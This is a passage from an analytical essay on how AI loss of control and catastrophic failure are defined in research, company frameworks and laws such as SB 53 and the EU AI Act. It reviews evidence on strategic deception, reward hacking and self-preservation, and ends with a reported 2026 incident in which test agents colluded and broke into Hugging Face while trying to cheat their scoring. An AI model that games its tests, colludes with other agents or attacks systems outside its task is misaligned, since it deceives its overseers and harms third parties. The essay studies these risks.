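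The failure in this scenario is an unrecoverable state. Only the loss of resilience that leads to it is gradual, and no AI system has to escape anyone's control. Kasirzadeh's two kinds of catastrophe therefore differ more in their causes than in what counts as failure, and her recommendations follow from the causes. Against a decisive catastrophe, where there may be a single dangerous project to guard, she recommends central controls like those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI development and emergency plans. Against an accumulative one, where there are too many devices and trading programs to guard, she wants many bodies to watch different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole system.

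Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has recovered from past collapses of civilisations. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly but weaker evidence that it would be permanent, since most of the disruption ended and the same connections helped distribute vaccines.

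Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity realistic and sees it as a reason to monitor for critical thresholds. But she leaves the values of those thresholds to later work, so a regulator who followed her advice on what to monitor still wouldn't know when to raise the alarm.

### Losing influence without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a failure that requires neither a collapse nor a disobedient AI. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems can't run without people. Companies need workers, whose wages also make them customers. Governments need taxpayers, as well as officials, who might refuse an order.

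Institutions look after people partly because they need their work, and they lose that reason if AI does the work better and more cheaply. Companies that keep humans in charge lose business to companies that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits may come to resemble one funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens. All of this could happen even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

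Kulveit and colleagues define people as disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They distinguish a relative form, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy, from an absolute form, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. The relative form could turn into the absolute form. Suppose, for example, that people receive 60 of the 100 units an economy produces. The economy then grows to 1,000 units while their share falls to 10%, so they receive 100 units, two thirds more than before. If competition from AI companies also makes land, energy and food ten times as expensive, those 100 units will buy only as much of these as 10 units used to.

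Kulveit and colleagues count the relative form as a failure because humanity would lose the ability to direct resources to purposes it chooses. Their reasoning resembles that of Bostrom, whose definition of existential catastrophe includes lost potential as well as lost lives. Many people would not call the relative form a failure, since everyone in it is better off.

Using one institution to make up for the failings of another can shift the burden to the second. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, the burden would move from the economy to politics, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

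Kulveit and colleagues recommend four kinds of response:

- Measure human influence, for instance by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, or how complex new laws are.
- Limit AI's influence, through compulsory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue or restrictions on what AI systems may own.
- Strengthen people's influence, with faster democratic procedures or AI delegates that represent their interests.
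- Study how to align a whole society of people and machines, which nobody yet knows how to do.

The first mitigation is detection and the rest are mostly prevention, as one would expect when Kulveit and colleagues call the loss effectively irreversible. They expect the limits to be stopgaps, because companies gain more from getting around a rule when the work it forbids is more valuable, and countries without the rule will grow faster. They say that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, and that intent alignment, making each AI system do what its designers intend, would not be enough. Christiano thought that success at intent alignment would keep his two stories from coming true. The same research can therefore be the main remedy for one slow failure and only part of the remedy for another.

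Who is responsible for mitigation also depends on whether loss of control is sudden or gradual. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats the two as separate risks. Leading AI companies typically test their models for abilities that could lead to sudden loss of control. Gradual loss of control arises from many systems interacting, so most of the work of managing it falls to the rest of society after a model's release, and the methods for doing so are less mature.

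### Would nobody object?

A gradual loss of control would leave people time to resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both leave out this resistance. In their scenarios, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička calls this technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. Historically, people have organised against technologies, fought over them and sometimes declined to use them.

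The expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before anyone has built it, just as a sound bank can fail because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity.

The criticism is partly right. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes protests and riots, but only as further damage. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and reply that governments could use AI to predict and prevent protests, and that strikes have little force if machines can replace the strikers. They differ from Jedlička largely on the order of events. Workers can threaten to strike while employers still need them, so an alarm could change the outcome, but probably only if it came early.

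A violent struggle over AI would not make the future safe either, because it would be the kind of vulnerable moment at which Christiano expected many systems to fail together.

In his exchange with Christiano, Shulman had also questioned whether people could stay in partial control for long. He argued that if AI is fairly well aligned, people will quickly use it to align the remaining systems and undo the damage, but if they have already lost the power to do that, they will soon lose nearly everything. Christiano agreed that the slow period might look brief to an onlooker. "Gradual" could mean a year or two, which leaves little time for annual statistics on human influence to be useful.

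### What the definitions say

By 2025, laws and official reports defined loss of control, and small differences in their wording can decide which incidents count. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, collected several of these definitions.

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which guides companies in following the EU's AI Act, refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The "or" means that losing any one of the three abilities is enough. "Reliably" makes the phrase broader still, since a model that usually obeys may still not obey reliably. The phrase doesn't require the loss to cause harm or to last.

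The 2025 International AI Safety Report, which experts from many countries wrote for governments, set a much higher bar for loss of control. AI systems had to be operating outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". The definition therefore excludes a case where a criminal steals a model and directs it successfully, because the criminal is in control.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) replaced "no clear path to regaining control" with a requirement that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The old wording depended partly on what people knew, because a way to regain control might exist that nobody could yet see. The new definition includes losses that people could reverse with great difficulty, which answers a question Stix and colleagues had raised about the 2025 edition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research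 Priorities* (2026) keeps the old wording, so both versions remain in use.

A bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control more broadly than any of these. Its definition covers a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", breaks its operators' rules or works outside the scope they intended. The list ends with unpredictable behaviour that is harmful to humanity, but on a natural reading the earlier items require no harm, so an ordinary software bug could qualify.

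The table applies the definitions literally to one real kind of case and two invented ones.

| Case | EU Code | International report, 2025 | International report, 2026 | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a database against instructions, and its user then stops it | Yes, if one lapse makes it unreliable | No | No | Yes |
| An agent copies itself widely, and engineers can remove it only by shutting down much of the internet for weeks | Yes | Doubtful, because the path is clear | Yes | Yes |
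| Officials approve whatever an AI system recommends and no longer understand it, but the off switch works | Probably not | Possibly | Possibly, if doing without it would cost too much | No |

The last row is close to gradual disempowerment, in which Kulveit and colleagues worry about AI systems that follow the rules. The bill's definition, though the broadest, doesn't cover this because it is about systems that break rules. The Singapore Consensus covers it explicitly, since its definition includes people "passively ceding control" as well as AI systems that undermine control.

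The wording also favours some mitigations over others. A company can check before release whether a model accepts a stop command, so the EU's definition suits prevention and early detection. The 2026 report's definition leaves room for recovery, because it includes losses of control that are extremely costly, but not impossible, to reverse. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency plans on the difference between these losses and irreversible ones. It also points out that an irreversible loss need not mean extinction, since people might survive indefinitely in a world they no longer run.

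### How severe, and how hard to stop

Stix and colleagues tried to infer what researchers mean by "loss of control" from the disasters they describe. They reviewed 130 works and kept the 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions. Only 12 scenarios gave enough detail to estimate their economic cost. Four of these ended in human extinction. The others included engineered pandemics, failures of critical infrastructure and a large war.

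They placed the 12 scenarios on a graph with two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people a scenario affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing. It excludes the difficulty of repairing damage already done, so a disaster could score low on persistence even if its damage were permanent.

Economic cost served as a proxy for both. The score on each axis is

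100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion),

so each tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points. A loss of $1.4 billion scores 62 and a loss of $550 trillion, the figure for human extinction, scores 100. The first of these marks the bottom of what Stix and colleagues consider loss of control. It comes from a US government assessment of which events matter at a national level, adjusted for inflation.

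| Degree | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, easy to contain | OpenAI's agent Operator, asked only to find the cheapest option, buys it without permission |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm, difficult and perhaps very costly to contain | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and people slowly get it offline |
| Strict loss of control | Maximum harm, impossible to contain | Human extinction |

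Eight of the 12 scenarios fell in the middle category. Stix and colleagues conclude that researchers generally use "loss of control" for something far worse than today's incidents, and that the EU's definition should not be read to cover deviations. The Code supports this reading because it describes loss of control as a systemic risk with a significant impact on the European market.

The evidence from the scenarios is weaker than it looks. Stix and colleagues chose works about the implications of future AI progress, which seldom cover minor failures such as an unwanted purchase. Requiring a cost estimate then removed 28 of the 40 scenarios, probably not at random, since some kinds of harm are much easier to price than others. They also excluded human disempowerment as too uncertain, so the graph can't show how common or how serious gradual loss of control is.

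Another problem with using one figure for both axes is that every scenario gets the same score for severity and persistence. Stix and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the two roughly equivalent for the scenarios they plotted. But a second axis is useful only for scenarios where the two differ. A one-day market crash might cost a trillion dollars and end by itself, while a small program that nobody can remove from the internet might cost very little each year, forever. Cost is also a poor guide at the top of the scale, where extinction scores the same as 55 wars costing $10 trillion each, although people could recover from every one of the wars.

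### Limiting what an agent can reach

One might expect three degrees of failure to lead to three sets of mitigations. Stix and colleagues instead recommend a single approach for both bounded and strict loss of control. Researchers do not agree on which abilities or tendencies would let an AI system cause either, or on how much of them would be too much. Decision-makers can still control the system's surroundings, and the advice concerns three parts of them:

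- The deployment context is the task and the setting. Before using AI in the armed forces, critical infrastructure or AI research itself, people should work out how a failure could spread to connected systems, and sometimes decide against using it.
- Affordances are the tools and opportunities available to the system. It should have only those it needs.
- Permissions are what the system is authorised to do with them. They should be the minimum that the task requires.

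For example, a hospital could let an agent see its appointment book and suggest changes, but not cancel operations or message patients. If the agent went wrong for any reason, staff would lose some time.

The advice is sensible and works against ordinary malfunctions as well as misalignment, but little of it depends on the taxonomy. It would be equally good for someone who used the EU's definition, or who only wanted to prevent accidents such as deleted databases. It is based more on uncertainty about what causes loss of control than on a particular definition of it.

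Stix and colleagues doubt that people will keep to such limits, because companies and governments gain by giving AI systems more access. They expect society to eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something triggers it. People would then have to prevent a loss of control indefinitely, with thorough testing, constant monitoring, constraints on what AI systems can do, and emergency plans. Kulveit and colleagues predicted the same commercial pressure. If they are right about its strength, minimum permissions will be hardest to maintain where AI is most useful.

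### Control in safety engineering

Safety engineers had been analysing loss of control for decades before AI researchers took up the term. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies Leveson's method to systems that contain AI. The method treats any organisation or machine as a set of controllers that keep processes within safe limits, called safety constraints. Control is lost when the system operates outside those constraints, which can happen even if the AI doesn't want anything and every component is working as designed.

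*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses four questions from the same tradition. Applied to a person who needs to stop an agent, they cover four ways for that to go wrong:

1. The operator sees accurate information but makes the wrong decision.
2. The operator makes the wrong decision because the information is late or false.
3. The operator sends the stop command, but it never reaches the agent.
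4. The command arrives, and the agent carries on.

Much of the writing on AI takeover concerns the fourth. The crash in Tempe, where the operator was looking at a phone and managers rarely checked, fits the first two better.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that people responsible for a system first list the losses they want to avoid and map who controls what. They recommend then going through each part, from the sensors to the controller's picture of the situation, with a list of prompts about how AI could make it fail. This identifies specific weaknesses to fix, which is more than most definitions of loss of control provide.

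The method depends on whose losses are listed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* takes the point of view of AI developers and their executives, and lists six losses. These include loss of human control over the company's internal infrastructure or code, lost revenue, damage to reputation and legal trouble, but not deaths among the public.

Barrett and colleagues also report a disagreement about whether loss of control is itself a harm. Most authors treat it as a hazard, a state that may lead to harm. Suppose an agent ignores its stop command for an hour but does no damage before engineers regain control. This was a near miss with a successful recovery if loss of control is a hazard, but if it is a harm, the failure had already happened before engineers regained control.

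The prompts so far cover only a simple system in operation. Barrett and colleagues have not fully worked out cases with many agents, AI that modifies itself, or no single controller. Gradual disempowerment is a case with no single controller, because no one person or office is in charge of the economy. The framework also leaves aside alignment and whether to build more capable AI at all.

### Control over what?

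*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) is about people's control over their own affairs, whereas most definitions are about their control over the AI. It defines control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not certain to be achieved, and to achieve them reliably. Just as a farmer who can't cook will go hungry after a good harvest, people who could command every AI system might still be unable to get what they want.

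Control in this sense requires four things. People must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The parts of the system they rely on must also have compatible goals. Each of these can fail separately, and an AI system can damage any of them without taking control itself. For example, if faulty AI disrupted food supplies, people would lose control of whether they eat.

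Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control, as they define it, has existed for a long time and does not require anything like superintelligence. They also treat it as a matter of degree that depends on who is losing control of what. Their recommendations address the four requirements at different scales, from groups that act together to humanity as a whole. They aim to protect people's ability to choose and pursue goals, whether or not people can direct every machine.

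This definition covers gradual disempowerment, which Stix and colleagues exclude, and it gives a clear reason to care about resilience. A town with its own food stores keeps more control during a disruption than a town without them, whatever the cause. But a power cut or a cancelled train could also count as a small loss of control, so a government could not declare an emergency based on this definition alone. It would also need a severity threshold, which raises the same measurement problems that Stix and colleagues faced.

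### How good is the evidence?

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) assess 19 experimental studies. They define loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer an AI system. They then narrow the subject to AI that seeks power and resists correction, and look for evidence of eight properties that could contribute to it.

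| Property | Meaning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Misleading people in order to reach a goal | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Getting a high score without doing the intended task | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Pursuing complex goals independently | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing the wrong goal in situations unlike training | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing what people believe or do | Weakly plausible |
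| Self-preservation | Acting to avoid shutdown or replacement | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Copying itself without human help | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | Weakly implausible |

Three of the researchers separately judged whether each study measured the property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They rated the study on each question as "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient", and settled disagreements by majority vote. A single "insufficient" made the evidence speculative, regardless of the other ratings. Otherwise, the evidence was weak if most ratings were "caution" and strong if most were "reasonable". The choice between "plausible" and "implausible" then depended on the direction of the result.

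The overall verdict was that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence and does not mean that the probability is low. The evidence was broadest for deception, with seven assessments. The two studies on replication pointed in opposite directions. The only study good enough to count as strong evidence found against situational awareness. Stricter scoring would change the verdict on situational awareness to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible".

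Uuk and colleagues did not model how the properties might combine, although an AI system that resisted correction would probably need several of them. They also excluded cases in which people hand over control, so their conclusion does not apply to gradual disempowerment. The models they covered date from mid-2025 or earlier and were, by their own account, already a generation behind the most capable ones.

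Uuk and colleagues recommend sustained investment in better tests, especially tests of what models do rather than what they say about themselves. They also want realistic test environments, independent evaluators and systems for reporting incidents after release. These are all forms of detection, and Uuk and colleagues admit that detection after release is not enough for the worst cases, which people might be unable to notice or reverse.

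No study in the review did well on whether its results would hold in the real world. The most convincing test of whether an AI system would escape is to give it a real opportunity. Several laboratories did this by accident in 2026, but no responsible laboratory would do it on purpose, so studies of the most dangerous properties may never do better.

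## 2023–2026: damage thresholds in company policies and laws

Companies need a definition of failure that their staff can apply when deciding whether to release a model, and states need one to decide which accidents companies must report. From 2023, companies and then legislatures began to write such definitions, often as numbers of deaths and dollars of damage. Most define failure as a catastrophic event, but how large the event must be varies widely.

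### How many deaths?

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) uses almost the same threshold for what it calls severe harm, but counts grave injuries as well as deaths. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (2024) also refers to severe harm, but it starts from what a model can do and gives no number of victims.

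California's bar is much lower. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier" models, meaning those that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

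- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human supervision
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Falling share prices do not count as property damage, so an AI-driven market crash could wipe out trillions of dollars without reaching the threshold.

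The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition in its amended form, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two states.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes even one death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Read literally, the infrastructure criterion excludes a month-long blackout that engineers eventually fix, though a death caused by the blackout would count. The Act also uses the term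 "systemic risk" for risks from the most capable general-purpose models that could significantly affect the European market and spread widely through the products built on a model. It sets no numerical threshold for the damage.

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which AI leads to actual harm, and an AI hazard as one that could plausibly lead to an incident. Under these definitions, a near miss is a hazard.

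| Text | Deaths | Money | Time frame | Must the harm come from one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50, counting serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage | None | Yes |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same | Same | None | Yes |
| EU "serious incident" | 1 | No figure; "serious" harm to property | None | Yes, but each one counts |
| EU "systemic risk" | No figure | No figure | None | No |
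| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands, counting grave injuries | Hundreds of billions | None, but the harm must be immediate or beyond remedy | Not stated |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Thousands, as an example | Hundreds of billions, as an example | None | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | No figure | No figure | None | Not stated |
| OECD "AI incident" | No minimum | No minimum | None | No, a series of events can count |

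The thresholds differ partly because they are used for different purposes. The EU uses "serious incident" to decide when a company must report something that has already happened, so a low bar makes sense. OpenAI uses "severe harm" to decide which dangers deserve its most demanding precautions, and says its other safety measures deal with many smaller harms.

None of the texts states a period. A single-incident rule can do without one, because it never adds up harm over time.

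### Sixty deaths

Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent to extort money and leaves it unsupervised. If the agent shuts down a hospital network and 60 patients die in one night, the incident exceeds California's threshold. If the agent instead attacks 60 clinics over a year and one patient dies at each, the death toll is the same, but no single incident comes close to the threshold.

The July 2025 version of SB 53 might have covered a slightly larger campaign of this kind. It required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries but allowed them to arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law lowered the threshold to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries but required them to arise from a single incident.

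| Invented case | SB 53 | July 2025 draft | EU "serious incident" | OpenAI "severe harm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attack kills 60 patients | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 60 attacks kill one patient each | No | No | Yes, 60 times | No |
| 120 attacks in one campaign kill one patient each | No | Yes | Yes, 120 times | No |
| A medical chatbot's faulty update kills 60 patients in one night | No | No | Yes | No |

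The chatbot fails California's test for a different reason. It kills enough people at once but does none of the three things the law lists.

The table treats each attack as a separate incident, but SB 53 doesn't define "incident", so a prosecutor could argue that one agent following one instruction caused a single long incident. Lawyers also disagree about what "in a single incident" modifies. The law firm Goodwin (2025) applies it to both deaths and damage, whereas Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* applies it only to property damage when describing New York's identical wording. If the Cybersecurity Law Report is right, 60 separate deaths would meet the threshold. But the list of three behaviours would then also apply only to property damage, so the faulty chatbot would meet the threshold too. Legislators seem unlikely to have written such a careful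 list for property damage alone, so Goodwin's reading is probably better.

### From a number of deaths to a safeguard

Nobody can test a new model by counting the people it will kill. Companies therefore turn the harm threshold into a capability threshold, a description of something the model must not be able to do without extra protection. OpenAI's framework does this for biological weapons roughly as follows:

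1. **Harm.** The company wants to prevent an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people.
2. **Route.** It identifies a way this could happen, such as a person without specialist training making a known biological weapon with a model's help.
3. **Capability.** It sets a "High" threshold, which a model crosses if it gives someone with a basic technical background meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.
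4. **Test.** Before release, staff run evaluations that stand in for this ability, since nobody can let novices practise with a real pathogen.
5. **Safeguard.** A model that crosses the threshold needs strong protection against misuse before release, and security that makes it hard to steal.

The framework also sets a "Critical" threshold for a model that could help an expert create a dangerous new pathogen or could make a biological threat with no human help. It requires OpenAI to halt development of such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

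The number of deaths matters only in the first step. Every later step concerns what the model can do, and the whole process finishes before the public can use the model. This strongly favours prevention, as does one of OpenAI's five criteria for choosing which dangers to track, that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". The case for prevention is weaker when a harm is instantaneous but can be remedied. A cyberattack can cut off a city's electricity in a second, but engineers may restore it within a day, and how quickly they do so could determine how many people die.

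For slow and scattered harms, OpenAI adopted a different mitigation, replacing prevention with detection. When it revised its framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion and manipulation from the dangers it tests for before release. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead restrict political uses in its terms of service and watch for violations once a model was in use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with Californian and European law, explains that monitoring after release may suit many of these risks better than testing beforehand.

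Changing the size of the harm had much less effect. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026, adopts California's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the company's own framework refers to "thousands" of deaths, at least 40 times as many. Yet the new framework's middle and top tiers for biological and chemical weapons repeat the older "High" and "Critical" thresholds almost word for word. This could be reasonable, since a model that helps a novice make a weapon might contribute to 50 deaths or 5,000. But it suggests that nobody derived the capability thresholds from a particular number of deaths. A company that took the lower number seriously might look for dangers that could kill 50 people but not thousands, such as an attack on a single chemical plant, and ask whether a weaker model could help with those.

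According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because staff could not rule it out. This cautious rule makes sense when a missed danger would do far more harm than an unnecessary safeguard. It also means that deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is partly a matter of judgement.

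The company writes the thresholds, runs the tests, decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and can change the rules. Fortune reported that until April 2025, OpenAI had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. The revised framework allows the release of high-risk models with safeguards, and OpenAI said it would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its rules again after a model called Astra came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed.

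On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model was the first to reach the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by strengthening the safeguards for its release. The 2025 rule permitted this because it called for a halt only until the company had specified adequate safeguards. A capability threshold therefore works less as a ban than as a requirement to add safeguards, which the company largely sets itself.

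SB 53 puts some limits on this freedom. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that covers thresholds, mitigations and the use of outside assessors. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also follow its own framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. The law doesn't require strict thresholds, so a company could make compliance easier by committing to less in its framework.

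### The missing probability

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The American laws and OpenAI's framework put a number on severity but not on probability. SB 53 requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". A developer that thinks its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to 60 deaths cannot tell from the law whether that risk is too high.

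In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung compare risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A risk threshold sets a limit on acceptable risk. For example, a model might be unacceptable if it raises the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they refer directly to what people care about, but they are much harder to evaluate reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They think regulators, who have more legitimacy than companies, should eventually decide how much risk is acceptable.

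The historical record gives little evidence about how likely an unprecedented event is, just as a run of clean tests gives little evidence about very rare failures. Establishing with 95% confidence that the chance of a catastrophe was below 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without one, during which the technology stayed the same. OpenAI's criteria make the problem worse because the company tracks only "net new" harms, which nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021, so there is no record of them from before advanced AI. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that these harms may call for significant safeguards even though they have never occurred.

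Analysts can instead break the event into steps and estimate each one. Suppose ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and a model gives each a 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6% a year. If both inputs are wrong by about a factor of three, the true figure could be as low as 0.9% (three groups with a 0.3% chance each) or as high as 60% (30 groups with a 3% chance each).

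With a capability threshold, a company judges once, when it writes the threshold, how much harm a given ability would cause, instead of repeating this calculation for every model. The judgement is still uncertain, and people can easily forget later that it was a guess.

### What a narrow rule leaves out

The main objection to a single-incident rule is that an AI system used by millions of people can do enormous harm through many small incidents. Sixty deaths in separate incidents are as bad as sixty in one, and harder to notice. The slow failures described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues might never include an incident that passed the threshold, or might include one only when it was too late to prevent them.

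Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object to another part of the American approach, the use of computing power to decide which models the law covers. An agent's capabilities also depend on its tools, its autonomy and where people use it. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of such a model may never learn what the model is doing on other people's computers, so Matias and Zhang want others in the supply chain to have reporting duties too.

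Supporters of a narrow rule can reply that it is easier to enforce. A reporting deadline has to start on some date, which is clearer for a single disaster than for deaths that accumulate slowly, where officials would also have to decide which deaths belonged together. California's legislators also wrote that they wanted targeted rules to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though they accepted that smaller developers' models might need further legislation later. The law leaves other legal duties in place, so the family of someone killed by a faulty chatbot can still sue, and prosecutors can still charge a criminal who uses an AI agent for extortion.

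This is a good reply to the charge that the law permits scattered harm, but it is less convincing as a reply to the charge that nobody will notice the harm. Courts hear about deaths one at a time, usually years later, and a family may not know that an AI system was involved. An annual count of deaths from similar causes would help, even if exceeding a set total led only to an investigation. The narrow rule is also less precise than it looks, since companies must still decide which risks are "foreseeable and material" and what counts as one incident.

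### After an incident

Under SB 53, a frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The categories are narrower than one might expect:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
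- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, if this leads to death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The loss-of-control category requires only one injured person, so if an agent escaped its developer's control and caused 60 separate deaths, they could lead to 60 reports. The same deaths might not lead to any reports if a criminal had deliberately used the agent.

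Only the deception category covers near misses. The July draft had also covered any unauthorised access to a model's weights, whether or not anyone got hurt. By September, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators had limited several categories to actual harm to meet opponents' concerns. As a result, a company whose model is stolen has no duty under these categories to report the theft until someone is injured, even though early warning might allow others to prevent the injury. Legislators had also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

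New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, counted from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. The deadline for urgent cases is again 24 hours. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations, and a new state office may consider requiring further information after an incident. Matias and Zhang warn that reports will be unreliable without agreed standards for what to record and how to investigate, and that the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

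The EU AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code of Practice gives them two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The Code also defines loss of control broadly. The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but in July 2026 amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed obligations for those systems.

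Reporting is a form of detection. It can support recovery if someone acts on the report, but SB 53 leaves most of the response to the developer, whose framework must describe how it identifies and responds to critical incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to investigating and containing incidents, fixing their causes and sometimes reviewing what went wrong. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In July 2025, the Assembly committee proposed that developers at least disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in an emergency, but the final law does not require this disclosure.

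## 2026: real incidents and the turn to response and recovery

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. No published account reports a death, and the damage was far below the thresholds in the new American laws. But nobody had told the agents to attack these targets. The incidents show how the definitions of failure differ in practice, because they count as failures under some definitions but not others. They also drew attention to what a company should do once prevention has failed.

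### The break-ins

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent had to break into a practice program and bring back a hidden code as proof, but some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two of the three investigators work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

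The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. They identified the attack as outside their task but joined in to help the other agents. The attack did not raise their scores, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to fool.

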